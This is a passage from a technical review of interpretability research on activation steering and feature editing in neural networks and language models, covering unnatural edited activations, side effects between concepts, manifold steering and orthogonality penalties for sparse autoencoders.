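Steering flips the decision to A in both cases. In the first, the flip depends entirely on $u_3$, a unit that is inactive for all four natural activations. A researcher who looked only at the output would think the edit had used the network's normal way of recognising A. In the second, the flip goes through $u_1$, which the network does use for one of the natural A activations.

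The paper also describes a test for such effects, which moves the edited activation to the nearest point in the convex hull of A's natural activations. In this network, the hull is the line segment between A's two natural activations. When the first edited activation is moved to the midpoint, its score drops to 0 and the flip disappears. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the flip came from leaving the natural region.

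The test doesn't support that conclusion. The midpoint is the average of two natural activations but is not a natural activation, and the network doesn't classify it as A. The second edited activation moves to the same midpoint and also loses its flip, although $u_3$ didn't contribute to that flip. The test therefore gives the same result for both edits. Grant and colleagues also suggest checking which units an edit switches on, and in this network that check distinguishes the two edits.

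### When does an unnatural activation matter?

Divergence from the natural activations can be harmless. For example, the activation may move in a direction that later layers don't use, or later layers may use only a coordinate's sign. Suppose they use only the sign of coordinate $b$, which is always positive and tends to be large when coordinate $a$ is large. Copying a small positive $b$ into an activation with a large $a$ could create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output would be the same as for a large $b$.

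Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmless depends on the researcher's claim. An unnatural activation may be good enough to show which coordinates can control an output, but it may mislead a researcher about which ones normally do. In another of their examples, the output depends on the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4,$$

and $h_1$ always equals $h_2$ in natural activations, so the two cancel. The target (1, 1, 1, 1) gives $y = 1$, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives $y = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ from source to target produces (1, 3, 1, 1), for which $y$ is also −1. The output now matches the source's, which seems to confirm that $h_2$ carries the decision, even though $h_3$ and $h_4$ determine it for every natural activation. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real networks.

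An edit may also look harmless in some contexts and cause an unintended output in others. An example is a version of the small network with a third class, C, and a number $v$ that represents the context. For natural activations, this network never outputs C unless $v$ is above 1.25. After the first edit, the activity of $u_3$ lowers this threshold to 0.75. Tests with $v$ below 0.75 would show only the intended change from B to A, but with $v$ at 1, the edited network outputs C. Ruling out such effects would require testing every possible context.

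### Pulling edited activations towards natural ones

To reduce the divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of DAS. For each edit, they find natural activations that already have the intended combination of values and average them to get a target $h_{CL}$. Training then penalises the distance between the edited activation $\hat h$ and this target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac12 \lVert \hat h - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac12 \cos(\hat h, h_{CL}).$$

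In a Llama-based language model, giving this term a small weight reduced the divergence without making the edits less successful. The researchers also tested a version that applies only to the coordinates that affect the output, using simulated activations with two such coordinates and 16 of pure noise. The divergence in those two coordinates fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while the share of successful edits stayed above 99%.

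They then trained the rotation on one group of classes and tested it on another. The new term gave better results than ordinary DAS training. Across 30 runs, the divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variance in success on the new classes. The runs also differed in their training objective, so this doesn't prove that the divergence itself caused the failures.

The method averages natural activations that have the intended combination, so it can't work if that combination never occurs. For a language model, researchers can often write a suitable text, and Grant and colleagues generated extra inputs to do this. The average may also be a poor target. In the small network above, the target for class A would be the midpoint, which the network doesn't classify as A. Grant and colleagues also note that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that an edit avoids silent units.

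### How a direction picks up a second concept

An edit can also go wrong by changing more than one concept. Take 1,000 captions with the same proportions as set A, so that 90% of the cows are on grass and 90% of the camels are on sand. Suppose a language model adds a vector $u$ to its activation when a caption mentions a cow and a perpendicular vector $g$ when it mentions grass. The steering vector for "cow" is the average activation for cows minus the average for camels:

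$$v = u + (0.9 - 0.1)\,g = u + 0.8g.$$

Steering towards "cow" therefore also steers towards "grass", although the model represents the two separately. Comparing only captions with the same background would give $v = u$.

A sparse autoencoder can make the same mistake. Suppose it has only one feature for these two concepts, and that feature is active exactly when a caption mentions a cow. The direction that gives the most accurate reconstruction is again $u + 0.8g$, because most captions that mention a cow also mention grass. Researchers call this feature hedging. A second feature for grass would let the autoencoder represent the concepts separately, but an autoencoder may not have enough features for every concept in a large language model.

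Some behaviours are also harder to capture with one direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 model. Each steering vector was the average of the differences between pairs of activations, and steering was more reliable when those differences pointed in similar directions.

### Side effects on related concepts

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, studied concepts that people associate with each other. They built directions for 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, from pairs of opposite words. They then steered the activations for a word such as "piano" along one scale and asked the model to place the word on another. Steering "piano" towards "beautiful", for example, can make the model more likely to call it soft.

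These side effects were larger for scales whose directions had a higher cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarities also matched how strongly the scales were correlated in a survey of 1,750 Americans. The three main components of the 32 directions accounted for over 45% of their total variation in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and over 33% in one with 70 billion. If the directions had been perpendicular, any three would have accounted for about 9%.

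Whether this side effect counts as an error depends on what we want to measure. A reader who learns that an object is beautiful might reasonably expect it to be softer, so the side effect could be part of the total effect of "beautiful". But the direction for "beautiful" already overlaps with the one for "soft", as in the example with cows and grass, so the edit may also add some softness directly. We can't tell from the model's answer how much of the change comes from each source.

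In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects on whole replies. They defined 67 behaviours, such as being concise or taking the initiative, and steered three language models towards each behaviour that steering could reliably change (47 to 52 per model). Another language model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They used these scores to build a cross-effect matrix, in which each entry shows how steering one behaviour changes another.

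Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, so disturbing the activations alone doesn't explain the effects.

A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, explained about 64% of the variance in each matrix. In ordinary replies, the main pattern among the same 67 behaviours explained only 8.6% to 10.0%. These figures measure different kinds of variation, but the gap suggests that steering makes behaviours change together more than they do in ordinary replies.

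Cosine similarity predicted these effects poorly, with even the best version explaining at most 23% of the variance. Because it is symmetric, it predicts the same effect of concept A on concept B as of B on A, but the two often differed. Where both effects were significant, they had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made replies disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough.

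This differs from the result for the semantic scales, possibly because Kozlowski and Boutyline recorded a choice between two adjectives, while the side effects in the other study could build up over a whole reply.

Ong and colleagues also predicted side effects without steering the model. They learned from ordinary text how activations change between two layers, as a linear map $W$, and how to read each behaviour $j$ from the later layer, as a vector $r_j$. The predicted effect of steering behaviour $i$ is then

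$$\hat M_{ij} = \langle W v_i, r_j \rangle.$$

This formula treats the steered and the measured behaviour differently, so it can predict the opposite sign when the two are swapped. For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

Editing a sparse autoencoder's features has similar side effects. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered with 300 features in each of four language models and measured side effects as the number of features that changed in a later layer, relative to the size of the effect on the output. Statistics available before steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to others, partly predicted this measure. Choosing features by these predictions clearly reduced side effects in GPT-2 small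 and Llama 3.1 8B, but the benefit was uncertain in Pythia and only partial in Gemma. The best predictor also varied between models, so a rule for choosing features with few side effects in one model may not work in another.

### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied concepts whose natural activations lie on a curve. When Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", its activations for the seven days form a loop. If the loop were a perfect circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass within 0.22 radii of the centre, far from the activations for any day. Manifold steering instead fits a smooth curve through the average activation for each day and moves the activation along it.

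The researchers compared the two routes by how far the model's output probabilities strayed from its natural ones along the way (lower is better).

| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, following the curve reduced this distance by a factor of 2.8. It also moved the model's answer through the days in order, while following the straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't next to each other. The researchers saw a similar difference in a network that predicts video frames of a car on a hill. Partway along the straight line, the car was blurred or in an ambiguous position, but along the curve it moved smoothly.

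Both routes start and end at the same two activations, so manifold steering is an improvement only for someone who wants an intermediate value, such as an age between 36 and 91.

These results show that the edits stay natural, but testing whether an edit changes only one concept requires measuring at least two. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model long lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model's predictions for the next number matched the mean and spread of the list. They then tried to raise the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Steering in a straight line towards the activations for a mean of 700 also made the predictions much more spread out, while steering along the curve largely preserved the spread.

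In this experiment, manifold steering came close to isolating the mean, but the researchers had fitted the curve to lists that all had a standard deviation of 100. If lists with higher means had also been more spread out, steering along a curve fitted to their activations would have changed both the mean and the spread.

Wurgaft and colleagues' own test with two concepts has the same feature. They gave the model sequences of words generated by a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid with a word at each position. They fitted a surface to the resulting activations and could move along it to change either the horizontal or the vertical position without changing the other. Every row of the grid occurs with every column, so the support is factorised. The researchers also knew each word's position. They have not yet tested more abstract concepts, such as persuasion, whose coordinates nobody knows in advance.

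Suppose instead that a model has learned only from captions with the proportions of set B, which has no camels on grass. If an edit starts from the activation for a camel on sand and must end at a natural activation with grass, it can only end at one for a cow on grass, as with backtracking.

### Training features to be perpendicular

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, try to stop an edit to one feature from affecting others. Let $f_j$ be the direction of feature $j$, with length 1. If a researcher raises the feature's value by $\delta$, a linear readout of every other feature $k$ changes by $\delta \langle f_k, f_j \rangle$. The total squared interference is

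$$\delta^2 \sum_{k \neq j} \langle f_k, f_j \rangle^2,$$

which is zero if feature $j$ is perpendicular to all the others. Miller and colleagues prove that the average of this sum over all features helps to limit how far the output can differ from that of an ideal isolated edit. They therefore penalise overlap between directions when they train a sparse autoencoder. They then insert the autoencoder into the language model Gemma 2 2B, so that all information passes through it, and train the rest of the model to work with it.

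The autoencoder has 65,536 features, but activations in this model have only 2,304 dimensions, so the feature directions can't all be perpendicular. In the best possible arrangement, two features have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. That is small for one pair, but the sum above, taken over all the other features, is still about $27\delta^2$. The theorem therefore can't guarantee an isolated edit in this model. Only 20 features are active at a time, which may make the interference smaller in practice.

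To test the method, Miller and colleagues found features for 12 male first names and used 30 arithmetic word problems about men. In each problem, they replaced one name's feature with another's, for 3,960 combinations. A successful edit should change the name and leave the rest of the solution the same. The table shows how often the new name appeared, how much of the original solution's text remained in the same order, and how far the distribution of active features changed.

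| Training | New name appears | Text kept (higher is better) | Change in features (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 62.2% | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| Strongest penalty | 74.9% | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The penalty clearly made the name swaps more successful, and the model solved about as many problems as before. The evidence that it reduced side effects is weaker. The last two columns changed only slightly, and two milder penalties made the text overlap worse than no penalty (0.746 and 0.730) and increased the change in features.

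First names are also an easy case. Miller and colleagues point out that the name doesn't affect the answer to an arithmetic problem, so the experiment doesn't test an edit that should change some later steps and leave others unchanged.

In another example, researchers replaced the feature for "Mike" with one that responds to text about aquariums. The model solved the problem correctly and called the man "Aquaman". Later layers turned an odd combination into a plausible name, so a sensible reply doesn't show that the edited activation was natural.

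Perpendicular directions also don't ensure that each feature represents one concept, because the penalty reduces overlap between features but can't separate concepts within a feature. In the example with captions, the merged direction $u + 0.8g$ could be perpendicular to every other feature in the autoencoder and still combine cows with grass.

If the features did match the concepts, a researcher could add grass to the model's representation of a caption about a camel without changing the animal. But if the model had learned only from the captions of set B, its later layers would then receive a combination of camel and grass that never occurred in training.
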